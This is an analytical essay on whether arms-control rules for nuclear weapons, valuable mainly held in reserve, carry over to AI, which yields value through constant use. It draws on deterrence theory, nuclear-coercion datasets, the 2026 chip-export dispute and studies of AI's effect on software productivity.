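# Nuclear Weapons Held in Reserve and AI in Constant Use: Which Rules for the Bomb Carry Over

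## The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI, and the terms it needs

Governments expect both nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) to shape the balance of power between states, and many proposals for governing AI borrow from the nuclear field. Some borrow an institution, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites for signs of weapons work. Others borrow rules for handling the bomb, such as a promise never to use it first, a cap on warheads, or a requirement that only the head of government can order a launch. States developed those rules for a weapon that none has detonated in war since the United States did so twice in August 1945. Companies, armies and individuals, by contrast, use AI systems all day. Whether the rules can work for AI depends on what each technology consists of and how it benefits its owner.

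### What a nuclear arsenal consists of

The warhead is the part that explodes. It releases energy by splitting atoms of uranium or plutonium, and most modern designs add a stage that fuses light atoms. A delivery system carries the warhead to its target, and can be an aircraft or a missile launched from a silo, truck or submarine. Early-warning satellites and radars watch for incoming missiles. A command system, meaning the leaders, staff officers, codes and communication links, carries any order to fire. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* estimates that the American command system includes more than 250 separate systems on the ground, in space, under the sea and in the air. Much of this machinery works around the clock, although no warhead goes off.

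Using a nuclear weapon means detonating it in conflict. Owning one, putting it on alert or threatening somebody with it is not use in this sense, though strategists sometimes include these too. First use means being the first side in a conflict to detonate one.

A counterforce attack aims at the other side's nuclear forces and their command system. If it succeeded completely, the victim could not retaliate. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive such an attack, and states hide missiles in submarines mainly to be able to launch one. When two rivals can each count on being able to launch a second strike, neither can expect to gain by attacking. Strategists call this situation mutual assured destruction.

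*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) outlines how the superpowers moved from an arms race to arms control. The United States started with a lead over the Soviet Union and enlarged its stockpile to keep it. As the lead shrank, planners weighed the advantages of first use, and states then turned to secure second-strike forces, which could survive an attack and retaliate. By the early 1960s much of the gap had closed. Bigger warheads, missiles carrying several warheads and better defences kept upsetting the balance, and the two governments eventually negotiated treaties to limit destabilising systems. New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

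### What an AI model is

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program for combining them. To train the model, the developer feeds it huge quantities of text and other data, has it predict what comes next, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate well. Training the largest models occupies many thousands of specialised chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months, and produces a file containing the final weights.

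A trained model's file does nothing until somebody runs it. Inference means running the model on a task, such as answering a tax question or analyzing a satellite photograph, and this is what "use" means for AI. Every run takes computing power, so an owner with more chips can run more copies at once. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It can search files, execute code or send messages, then use the result to choose the next step, and it can continue for hours if needed.

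A warhead is destroyed when it detonates, but running an AI model leaves its weights unchanged, and anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop its spread, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. They do see one useful resemblance in that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and advanced chips for a model. This resemblance is loose, because plutonium stays in the bomb, while the same chips can train a model and then run it for as long as they last.

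### Who makes the comparison, and what for

Analysts have likened AI to at least fifty things, among them electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press, and writes that it appears to have become the dominant one. People use it for opposite purposes. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme to acquire advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Others cite the same history to call for inspectors and treaties.

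For the scholarly side there is a systematic review. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched academic databases and the web for works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI, and selected 43. Hatz sorts them into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** These works go back to the years around the first bomb, to see how scientists and governments dealt with a technology that was only just possible. A favourite case is the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body.
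- **International security and strategy.** Here the borrowing is mostly from deterrence theory, as in a proposal that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.
- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is the usual model, and verification the usual worry.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** Researchers look at how regulators oversee nuclear power stations, along with aircraft and medicines, and at who pays after an accident.

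The domestic group differs from the others because rules for reactors already assume constant operation, since a power station has to run to be useful. If carrying rules over from something that states almost never use is a problem, it applies to rules about the bomb but not to much of what regulators learned from reactors.

Hatz also lists the differences that these authors concede. AI is software and hard to detect, while bombs and their ingredients are physical. AI is also developing much faster. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear work from early on. Outsiders would struggle to verify what a state is doing with AI, and no event has produced agreement about its danger as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. The critics add that AI has applications across the whole economy. None of these differences is specifically about how often the owner uses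 the technology, though the last comes close.

Hatz argues that the analogy is still useful despite these many differences, because the reviewed works do more with it than copy institutions. They borrow a vocabulary for strategic problems and treat the boldness of early nuclear proposals as justification for discussing bold ones now. They also learn from the comparison's failures. If a policy worked for nuclear weapons but would not work for AI, Hatz considers that discovery a lesson in itself. For example, arms control inspectors can count missiles but could not count software in the same way, so several researchers proposed controls on chips instead.

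A failed comparison does seem informative, but only if one can say which difference made it fail. A list of ten differences does not show this, since a given rule may depend on only one of them. The 43 works in the review probably also lean towards people who found the comparison worthwhile, because Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendation for AI.

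Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, give three reasons for relying on the nuclear case: the stakes are comparable, no other field has so long a record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. After a short history of the arms race, they add that one "can insert AI in place of nuclear weapons" and see a similar story. Their sentence about enlarging a stockpile to protect a lead still works fairly well if chips replace warheads, but the one about the advantages of first use does not obviously work, because it is unclear what the first use of AI would be.

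The Modern War Institute article is more cautious. It defends a partial analogy, arguing that strategic studies has no other body of thought as rich as nuclear deterrence theory, but it also lists ways the analogy fails. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and no comparable method will reveal a rival's breakthrough in AI. The bomb's effect was immediate and visible to all, while technologies with broad applications have tended to take years or decades to spread.

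### The objection that AI is not a weapon

Critics of the comparison usually start from the idea of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which many sectors use and which improves as they adapt to it. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the case most directly, concluding that AI is "not a weapon at all". It argues that armies will put AI into weapons, but that most applications will be commercial or will serve military purposes other than weapons, such as decision support. It adds that no input to AI is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, because rivals can smuggle chips, learn to make them, or use better algorithms that need fewer of them.

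Klyman and Piliero also argue that harmless and harmful uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors have something definite to look for. No comparable step separates a harmless AI model from a harmful one, because the same model that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

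The AI Frontiers commentary comes closest to the question of use when it argues that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, while that of AI is continuous. A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old and crude one changes how others treat it, whereas the value of AI rises with its performance. This is probably true of AI today, but whether value rises with quality is a separate question from whether it requires operation. An aircraft carrier, which the commentary also classes as continuous, is worth more the better it is, yet a good part of its value to its owner comes from simply being in view. The commentary allows that a breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might bring back the binary effect by giving its creator a lasting lead, though it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

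### The quarrel over chips

The comparison reached a wide public in 2026 through a dispute over whether American firms should sell advanced AI chips to China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, opposes the sales. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said at Davos in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, he responds to the claim that America wins when the world builds on American technology by saying this is like arming North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

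Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has rejected the comparison several times. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a version of the Boeing line to him in April, Huang said that comparing AI to any of it "is lunacy". Patel tried enriched uranium, which also has good and bad applications, and Huang called that "a lousy analogy". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports the reason Huang gave a Stanford class: a billion people have Nvidia GPUs, and he recommends them to family and friends, but he would not recommend an atomic bomb to anyone. Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake, because Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic's competitors in China would like to buy them.

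Both sides argue about AI as something in constant use. In his essay, Amodei fears drone swarms, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and machine advice on strategy, nearly all of which would do their harm by running day after day. Patel's best argument in the interview was that a million copies of an AI hacker would be far more dangerous than a thousand, so the chips that run the copies matter as well as the ones that train the model. Huang replied that the same could be said of microprocessors or electricity. None of these arguments depends on AI resembling a weapon that sits in a silo. Amodei's comparison is about the folly of selling a rival something dangerous, and it could be right about that without showing whether, say, a no-first-use pledge would make sense for AI.

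### The argument in four steps

A capability can be valuable to its owner in two ways. Value in reserve is what it is worth while it goes unused, because others expect that the owner could use it. Value in use is what it yields each time somebody operates it, or for as long as they do. The case against carrying nuclear rules over to AI can be stated in these terms.

1. Nuclear weapons are valuable chiefly in reserve.
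2. AI is valuable chiefly in use.
3. Some nuclear prescriptions work only for things that their owners rarely or never use.
4. So those prescriptions have no counterpart for AI.

The prescriptions are no-first-use pledges, thresholds that separate weapons not yet used from those already in use, limits on how quickly a weapon can be launched, safeguards against accidents, central authority over release, and caps on stockpiles.

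The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3 without step 1, given the unstated assumption that owners will constantly use what is valuable to use. Step 1 gives a reason to believe step 3. If states keep nuclear weapons in order not to fire them, we would expect them to write rules based on the assumption that the weapons will not be fired.

Every step is open to challenge. One objection to step 1 is that an arsenal is hardly idle. Submarines patrol, crews stand watch and leaders make threats, and deterrence theorists from Bernard Brodie to Thomas Schelling considered the threat itself a use of the weapons. An objection to step 2 is that owners sometimes hold AI back. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at finding security flaws for immediate public release. A decisive capability, strong enough to let its owner overcome or disarm every rival, might also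 be most valuable as a threat.

Step 3 needs checking rule by rule. A pledge not to use a weapon first plainly requires that nobody has used it yet. But a lock against unauthorised use seems useful however often authorised people use the system. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an AI equivalent of the coded locks on American warheads.

The word "AI" in the conclusion is also broad, covering both a spelling checker and a system that could shut down a power grid. Even if step 2 holds for AI as a whole, an owner might leave a particular capability unused for years while running its other models all day. A rule that makes no sense for those models could still work for that capability.

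## How nuclear weapons have value without being detonated

The first step of the argument, that nuclear weapons are valuable chiefly in reserve, is nearly as old as the weapons. Within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, turned from sea power to nuclear strategy. In the introduction to the book that followed, *The Absolute Weapon* by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946), Frederick Dunn remarks that it was becoming very hard to see how anyone could fight a tolerable war. Brodie's own essay in the book concludes that the military's chief purpose had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". The Air & Space Forces Association's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013) reprints a long extract from the essay.

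Brodie thought the bomb compressed the violence of war into a few days rather than increasing it, since ordinary explosives and incendiaries can also destroy a city. An aggressor could destroy its opponent's cities and still lose its own hours later, so even a guaranteed victory would not be worth the losses. But this holds only if the victim can retaliate. Brodie warned that a state able to use the bomb without fear of retaliation would find aggression more tempting than before, so he put a protected ability to retaliate ahead of everything else in American security policy. Once both sides had that ability, he thought, it would make relatively little difference which had more bombs.

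### The power to hurt

Thomas Schelling, an economist, gave the idea a more general form in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966). He distinguishes brute force, which takes or holds something regardless of what the opponent wants, as when an army occupies a town, from the power to hurt, which gains something only if the victim changes his behaviour to avoid the pain. Brute force works by being used, while the power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve". Schelling gives the example of the hold that police use to walk a man to jail. If they knocked him out, somebody would have to carry him. A grip that threatens pain, and eases as long as he walks, gets him to walk there himself.

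A threat of this kind has to meet several conditions:

- The victim has to know what the threatener wants.
- The harm has to depend on what the victim does.
- The victim has to believe that complying will spare him. If he expects to die either way, he has no reason to comply.

Schelling adds that the two sides' interests must not be wholly opposed. A state that valued its enemy's suffering above any concession would inflict that suffering rather than threaten it.

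Some real threats have failed to meet these conditions. In October 1969 Richard Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for more than two weeks, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to settle the war. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) recounts that Nixon wanted the Soviets but not the American public to notice, so the alert was small enough to look like a bluff. Nobody clearly connected it to a demand, so the Soviets had to guess its purpose.

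The power to hurt is much older than the bomb, but according to Schelling, nuclear weapons changed the order of events in war. In earlier wars, an army usually had to beat the opposing army before it could do its worst to the population behind it. A state with nuclear missiles can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, even while losing the war. Opposing armies can cancel each other, but one side's power to hurt does not cancel the other's, so two rivals can ruin each other even though they cannot both overpower each other.

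Relying on this power for defence is odd. Schelling points out that killing a hundred million people in the Soviet Union would have done nothing to stop a Soviet attack, especially if it came after the attack had landed. A government that had just lost its cities would gain little by carrying out its threat. An attacker can work this out in advance, so it is unclear why the threat should deter anyone.

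### How likely the punishment has to be

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose an attacker gains *B* if nobody punishes the attack, and suffers a net loss of *C* if somebody does. Let *p* be the probability of punishment as the attacker sees it, and count leaving things alone as zero. On average the attack then yields (1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*. The threat deters when this is negative:

*pC* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to *p* > *B*/(*B* + *C*).

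If the prize is worth 10 and the attacker would lose 20 if punished, the threat deters only when *p* is above 10/30, or about 33%. If the attacker would lose 1,000, *p* only has to be above 10/1,010, or about 1%. A threat to destroy every large city can therefore deter even an attacker who doubts it will be carried out. Brodie had argued that because "the prediction is more important than the fact", retaliation did not need to be certain, as long as there was a good chance of it or a belief that there was.

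The same arithmetic shows why Schelling insists on assurance. Suppose the attacker thinks it will suffer *C* with probability *q* even if it does nothing, perhaps because it fears that the other side is about to strike. Its expected loss from holding back is then *qC*, and the threat deters only when (*p* − *q*)*C* > (1 − *p*)*B*. Deterrence therefore depends on the gap between the two probabilities, and if *q* equals *p*, the threat fails however large *C* is. With *B* at 10, *C* at 1,000 and *p* at 50%, it fails once *q* reaches 49.5%.

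The model leaves out at least one important fact, that *p* and *C* are not independent. The worse the threatened harm, the harder it is to believe that anyone would inflict it, particularly if they would suffer the same in return. If raising *C* from 20 to 1,000 cuts the attacker's estimate of *p* from 50% to 2%, the threat still works, but it fails if the estimate falls to 0.5%. People disagree about what nuclear weapons are good for largely because they disagree about how far *p* falls, and in which situations.

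### Has anyone used them since 1945?

Whether the weapons have gone unused depends on which of four things "use" refers to. The loosest sense is possession. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1956 that open threats had become unnecessary, since every calculation of risk would have to include the Soviet stockpile anyway. A second sense is alerting, which makes the weapons readier to fire, as when American forces moved to their second-highest alert level during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Then there are explicit threats. During the Suez crisis of 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, asked the British prime minister what position Britain would be in if stronger states attacked it with "rocket weapons". The last and narrowest sense is detonation in conflict, as at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. (Test explosions are closer to alerting. The Soviet Union set off about twenty in the autumn of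 1958 while it was demanding that Western troops leave Berlin.)

Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers, thought it a serious mistake to count only detonations as use of nuclear weapons. When Kingsbury (2023), in *The Man Who Leaked the Pentagon Papers Is Scared*, asked him why nobody had used them since 1945, he replied, "We have seen nuclear weapons used many times." He said both sides in Ukraine were using them at that moment, as a bank robber uses a gun without pulling the trigger. He had been making this point for decades. *A gun at your head* (Rai, 2013) quotes him saying in 1981 that every president from Truman to Reagan, with the possible exception of Ford, had felt compelled to consider or prepare a nuclear attack during a non-nuclear conflict.

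Rai also draws on Carol Atkinson, an academic who once advised on intelligence aboard the American airborne nuclear command post. Atkinson argues that its crews were using nuclear weapons all the time, much as a man uses a gun by letting others see it in his waistband. Her main example is the 1991 Gulf War. The American secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq in the strongest terms against using chemical or biological weapons, although Washington had already decided not to respond with nuclear weapons. Iraq, which had used chemical weapons heavily against Iran, did not use them against American forces. Atkinson credits the threat. That is plausible, but the order of events doesn't prove it, and Iraq may have had other reasons.

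The gun comparison is a weak objection to the claim that nuclear weapons are valuable chiefly in reserve. A robber's gun is useful because the clerk believes it will go off and it has not yet done so. If the robber fires, he may get no money, and he faces a murder charge. Atkinson comes close to conceding this when she writes that weapons that become instruments of death stop being instruments of influence. Ellsberg and Schelling describe the same mechanism, which Ellsberg calls "use".

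His objection does weaken the careless claim that arsenals have sat harmlessly in storage. He said that a gambler's luck eventually runs out, and a state that keeps making nuclear threats does run some risk each time. He may have counted too many cases as threats, though. In his own comparison with pointing a gun, the victim has to see the weapon. In 1968 the American commander in Vietnam secretly set up a group to study using tactical nuclear weapons to defend the base at Khe Sanh, and President Johnson stopped the work when the press heard of it. Such planning is alarming, but it cannot coerce an opponent who doesn't know about it. Downes and Glaser also reject a favourite example, Eisenhower's claim that a nuclear threat ended the Korean War, because none of the ways he supposedly delivered the threat stands up to scrutiny.

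### Weapons meant to win a war

Some strategists value nuclear weapons for what they could do in a war, above all in a counterforce attack. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* describes recent studies by Keir Lieber, Daryl Press, Austin Long, Brendan Green and others that find states have kept trying to make their rivals' nuclear forces vulnerable. If Brodie was right that numbers hardly matter once both sides can retaliate, these efforts look like a great waste of money.

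Spending on counterforce, the ability to destroy most of a rival's missiles on the ground, might reduce *C*, the harm a state has to fear. If *C* falls from 1,000 to 20, the rival's threat has to be 33% believable to work, instead of 1%. Charles Glaser, who reviewed a book in this tradition for H-Diplo | ISSF, doubts that superiority matters when both sides can still devastate each other. He and Downes argue that a smaller force can already destroy everything of high value if many of its weapons survive, so extra warheads on the other side add little leverage. On that view, counterforce would have to be nearly perfect to reduce *C* enough.

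Counterforce strikes, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons, would be useful in a war because a missile destroyed in its silo cannot hit a city. They are brute force in Schelling's sense, and an exception to the claim that nuclear weapons only hurt. But no state has launched such an attack on a nuclear rival. The closest any state has come to benefiting from counterforce was by threatening it. In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on an island in the Ussuri River and killed about thirty soldiers. Moscow wanted China to resume talks about the border. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, and Mao Zedong ignored them. In August, Soviet diplomats began asking the United States and other governments how they would react to a strike on the real sites. After the director of the CIA told reporters about these inquiries, Chinese leaders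 ordered the evacuation of big cities and had residents dig shelters. They later agreed to talks.

A strike would have served Moscow poorly, because both governments expected it to lead to an endless ground war. Threatening a strike got China to resume talks without starting that war. The threat gained Moscow little else, since China made no concessions once the talks began.

### Whether arsenals help to compel

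The Soviet threat of 1969 was an attempt at compellence, which means making an opponent do something it otherwise would not, such as hand over territory. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act. Most theorists think compellence is harder, yet the inequality has the same form for both. If a state would keep something worth *B* by refusing a demand, and would lose *C* if the threatener carried out its threat, it should give in when *p* exceeds *B*/(*B* + *C*). So if nuclear weapons deter better than they compel, the most likely reason is that targets find compellent threats less believable.

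*Standoffs*, a chapter of Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's 2017 book on nuclear coercion, argues that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to backing demands, because a state making demands rarely has its own survival at stake. If it launched a nuclear attack over a disputed province or an objectionable policy, it would face severe sanctions, isolation and new enemies. The attack would often destroy what the state wanted or fail to deliver it, since a warhead cannot occupy a city or free a hostage, as conventional forces can.

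To test this, they used a dataset of 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which a state demanded a change and threatened force if the target did not comply. Some threats came from several states at once, so the data contain 242 pairs of challenger and target, and in 49 of those the challenger had nuclear weapons. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force.

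| Share of threats that succeeded | Nuclear-armed challenger | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 20% | 32% (no nuclear weapons) |
| Challenger has them, target does not | 16% | 33% (all other pairs) |
| All threats, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% (no nuclear weapons) |
| Non-nuclear targets only, other factors held constant | 24% | 40% (no nuclear weapons) |

After adjusting for the military balance, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference between the success rates of nuclear challengers and other challengers. They therefore found no sign that nuclear weapons help threats succeed, though this does not show that the weapons make threats fail. The result held when they counted warheads or accepted partial compliance as success. They also checked whether nuclear challengers make harder demands. By their measure,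 nuclear challengers tended to make easier ones, with 51% of their demands concerning territory or leadership, against 72% for other challengers. Nuclear challengers were not noticeably bolder either, making shows of force in 78% of cases, against 74% for the others.

Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite result from other data. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to win. He reasons that the superior side would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a greater risk of one and hold out longer. In a 2013 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, he attacked the rival dataset for producing "bizarre" results. In some of its statistical models, weaker states appeared to make more successful threats, which he took as evidence of faulty coding.

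Kroenig's own data have problems that look at least as serious. He used a general database of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann report that about 85% of its entries contain no coercive threat at all. In the Congo hostage crisis of 1964, for example, neither superpower threatened the other, but the database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat because Belgian paratroopers rescued hostages using American aircraft and the Soviets complained. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, add that Kroenig's dataset includes each pairing twice, and that the superior and inferior sides differ so much in other respects that the answer depends on the choice of statistical model. In their reanalysis, an assured second strike consistently predicted victory, which is close to what Brodie would have expected.

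Others besides Kroenig have criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's work. Reviewers of their book in H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* noted that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could bias any comparison with states that did not build them. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises (2019)* argues that nuclear crises follow several logics, which would help explain why the findings change with the cases and coding rules a researcher picks.

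Downes and Glaser think both camps have mostly studied the wrong events. Only 12% of the nuclear challengers' cases in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data involve a nuclear threat, and only 17% of Kroenig's do. Downes and Glaser count just ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945 and judge three successful: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962 and the second Soviet threat to China in 1969. That is a 30% success rate, but with ten cases, reclassifying one changes the rate by ten percentage points. Sechser and Fuhrmann, for example, code the second Soviet threat as a failure because of how the talks ended. Even the Cuban case is unclear, because Kennedy gave up American missiles in Turkey as part of the settlement, and news that American forces had moved to their second-highest alert level reached Moscow too late to affect Khrushchev's decision to withdraw.

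*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) explains why a simple success rate for nuclear threats may mislead. A state that expects a nuclear threat and cannot bear the risk will back out early, so the states still in the crisis when the threat arrives are those willing to bear it. Warhead counts are then a poor guide to who will win. If the threat comes as a surprise, no state has had the chance to back out, and the nuclear balance should matter more.

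On the whole, the sceptics seem to have the stronger case, at least on the narrow point that owning the bomb has not made states' everyday demands more successful. This lowers the value of holding nuclear weapons in reserve, but it does not show that their value comes from detonating them. An arsenal may protect what its owner already has but do little to help it get more. None of these datasets, however, tests whether arsenals provide that protection. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, allow that the weapons may work for deterrence, but an attack that never comes leaves nothing to count, and it might never have come anyway. The belief that arsenals deter rests more on the logic of the inequality than on measurement.

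### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Schelling argues that even the two wartime detonations were valuable mainly for coercing Japan's leaders. He grants that the bombs had some direct military value, but says that destroying two industrial cities gained the United States little militarily. In his view, the bomb on Hiroshima was aimed politically at "the survivors in Tokyo", to pressure them with the harm it did and the threat of more. After the attack, President Truman warned Japan to accept American terms or expect "a rain of ruin from the air". Before that day, the United States had made no nuclear threat, and Japan's leaders had not known that the weapon existed.

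The detonation made the threat believable at once. Downes and Glaser quote the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, according to whom most of the Japanese cabinet knew by the next day that more cities might be bombed. How much this contributed to the surrender is still disputed, because the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria on the day of the Nagasaki bombing and the cabinet stayed divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened. Downes and Glaser conclude that the bombs played at least a significant part.

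A weapon's value in reserve may depend on somebody having used it. Schelling allows for this when he says that people often communicate the power to hurt by some performance of it. In 1847 an American army holding Mexico City got the peace terms it wanted without having to describe what it could do to the capital, because Mexico's government had seen the same army shell Veracruz into surrender. Hiroshima probably helped make every later nuclear threat credible in a similar way, including threats by other countries. None of the other states that built the bomb has detonated one in war, but their rivals have still taken them seriously.

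## How AI produces advantage by being used every day

Unlike a nuclear arsenal, an AI model usually brings its owner nothing until somebody runs it. Suppose the owner runs it *n* times a year, an average output is worth *v*, and each run costs *c* in computing and *k* in the time people spend checking the result. The year's gain is then

*n*(*v* − *c* − *k*),

which is zero if *n* is zero. The inequality for deterrence had no term for how often anyone fires the weapon.

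The other terms change as people use the technology. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts. The bigger gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. An organisation that adopts AI faces similar choices about who checks the output, which steps it can drop and what staff should do instead.

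Using AI can also make later use more effective. Staff learn which tasks to hand over and how to describe them, while the model's developer sees where users accept or correct its answers, which it could not learn from a model nobody used. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a post in the AI-training newsletter Interconnects, suggests that companies that keep their weights private may pull ahead in one technical area partly by training directly on user feedback.

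### What happened when programmers adopted AI

Researchers can watch these steps most closely in programming, where software records every change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the team accepts). The company put no limit on AI spending. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

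Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after the developer started using the tools. They compared this with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Starting to use AI accounts for a rise of only about 12%, and the rest is associated with accumulated use. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

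This fits the idea that people get better at using AI by using it, but there are other explanations, such as that productive developers may use AI more. The average gain was 1.32-fold after three months and 1.41-fold after nine, so time alone did not add much. Two alternative statistical methods gave smaller gains, of about 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the usual 5% level. The effect seems fairly certain to be positive, but its size is much less certain.

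The clearest change was in how the company checked code. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, though this measure would miss defects nobody had yet noticed. In the formula's terms, the company kept *k* down by using more AI.

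*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what became of the extra code. The study used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The first generation of tools completed code as the developer typed, the second wrote and edited it alongside the developer, and the latest worked alone on assigned tasks. The table gives the average effect of adopting all three.

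| Stage of the work | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every stage. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any of the four.

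They put the shrinkage down to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines what arrives from the previous one with human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version shows how strong this is. Let *A* be the AI's contribution and *H* the human one, give them equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

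*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling *A* while *H* stays at 1 raises output by about 21%, and even making *A* infinite raises it by only 26%. To gain more, the organisation has to ease the limit set by *H*, either by freeing people for the stage that is short of them or by letting AI do that stage too.

Both studies cover software, where AI is further advanced than in most other work. They count code changes, which does not measure what the code is worth. They also end before the strongest models on the market in December 2026 were released. If newer models can review and release software, not just write it, the bottlenecks Demirer and colleagues found may ease.

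### The national figures

The national statistics show even less. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. He used the Federal Reserve's forecasting model and added the spending on data centres and their equipment above its earlier trend. This extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. The estimated effect on GDP is much smaller mainly because he assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

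These numbers count the demand that the spending creates and leave out any productivity gained from running the models, so they don't measure the economic value of AI. In Furman's calculation, the buildings would have raised GDP by the same 0.3% if nobody had switched the computers on. A government that spent as much on missile silos would also have added to demand. Furman thinks productivity is starting to rise slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

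In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge AI's effect on overall productivity growth to be small so far. They report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that excludes gains from working existing staff and equipment harder. That measure grew by 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026, while output per hour grew by roughly 2.5%.

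These results put a limit on how much AI's daily use has yielded for the economy as a whole, but they do not suggest that AI is worth more unused. If a technology produces its benefits through use and most firms barely use it, the national gain should be small. However, none of these figures compares countries, and a gain that every rival shares equally would not change the balance of power.

### Jeffrey Ding's diffusion argument

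*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is a book by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Its central claim, according to Wellisz (2024) in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, is that how widely a country adopts general-purpose technologies drives long-run growth and determines which nations rise. Ding argues against the older leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by being first to dominate a few new industries and collecting the profits while it is ahead.

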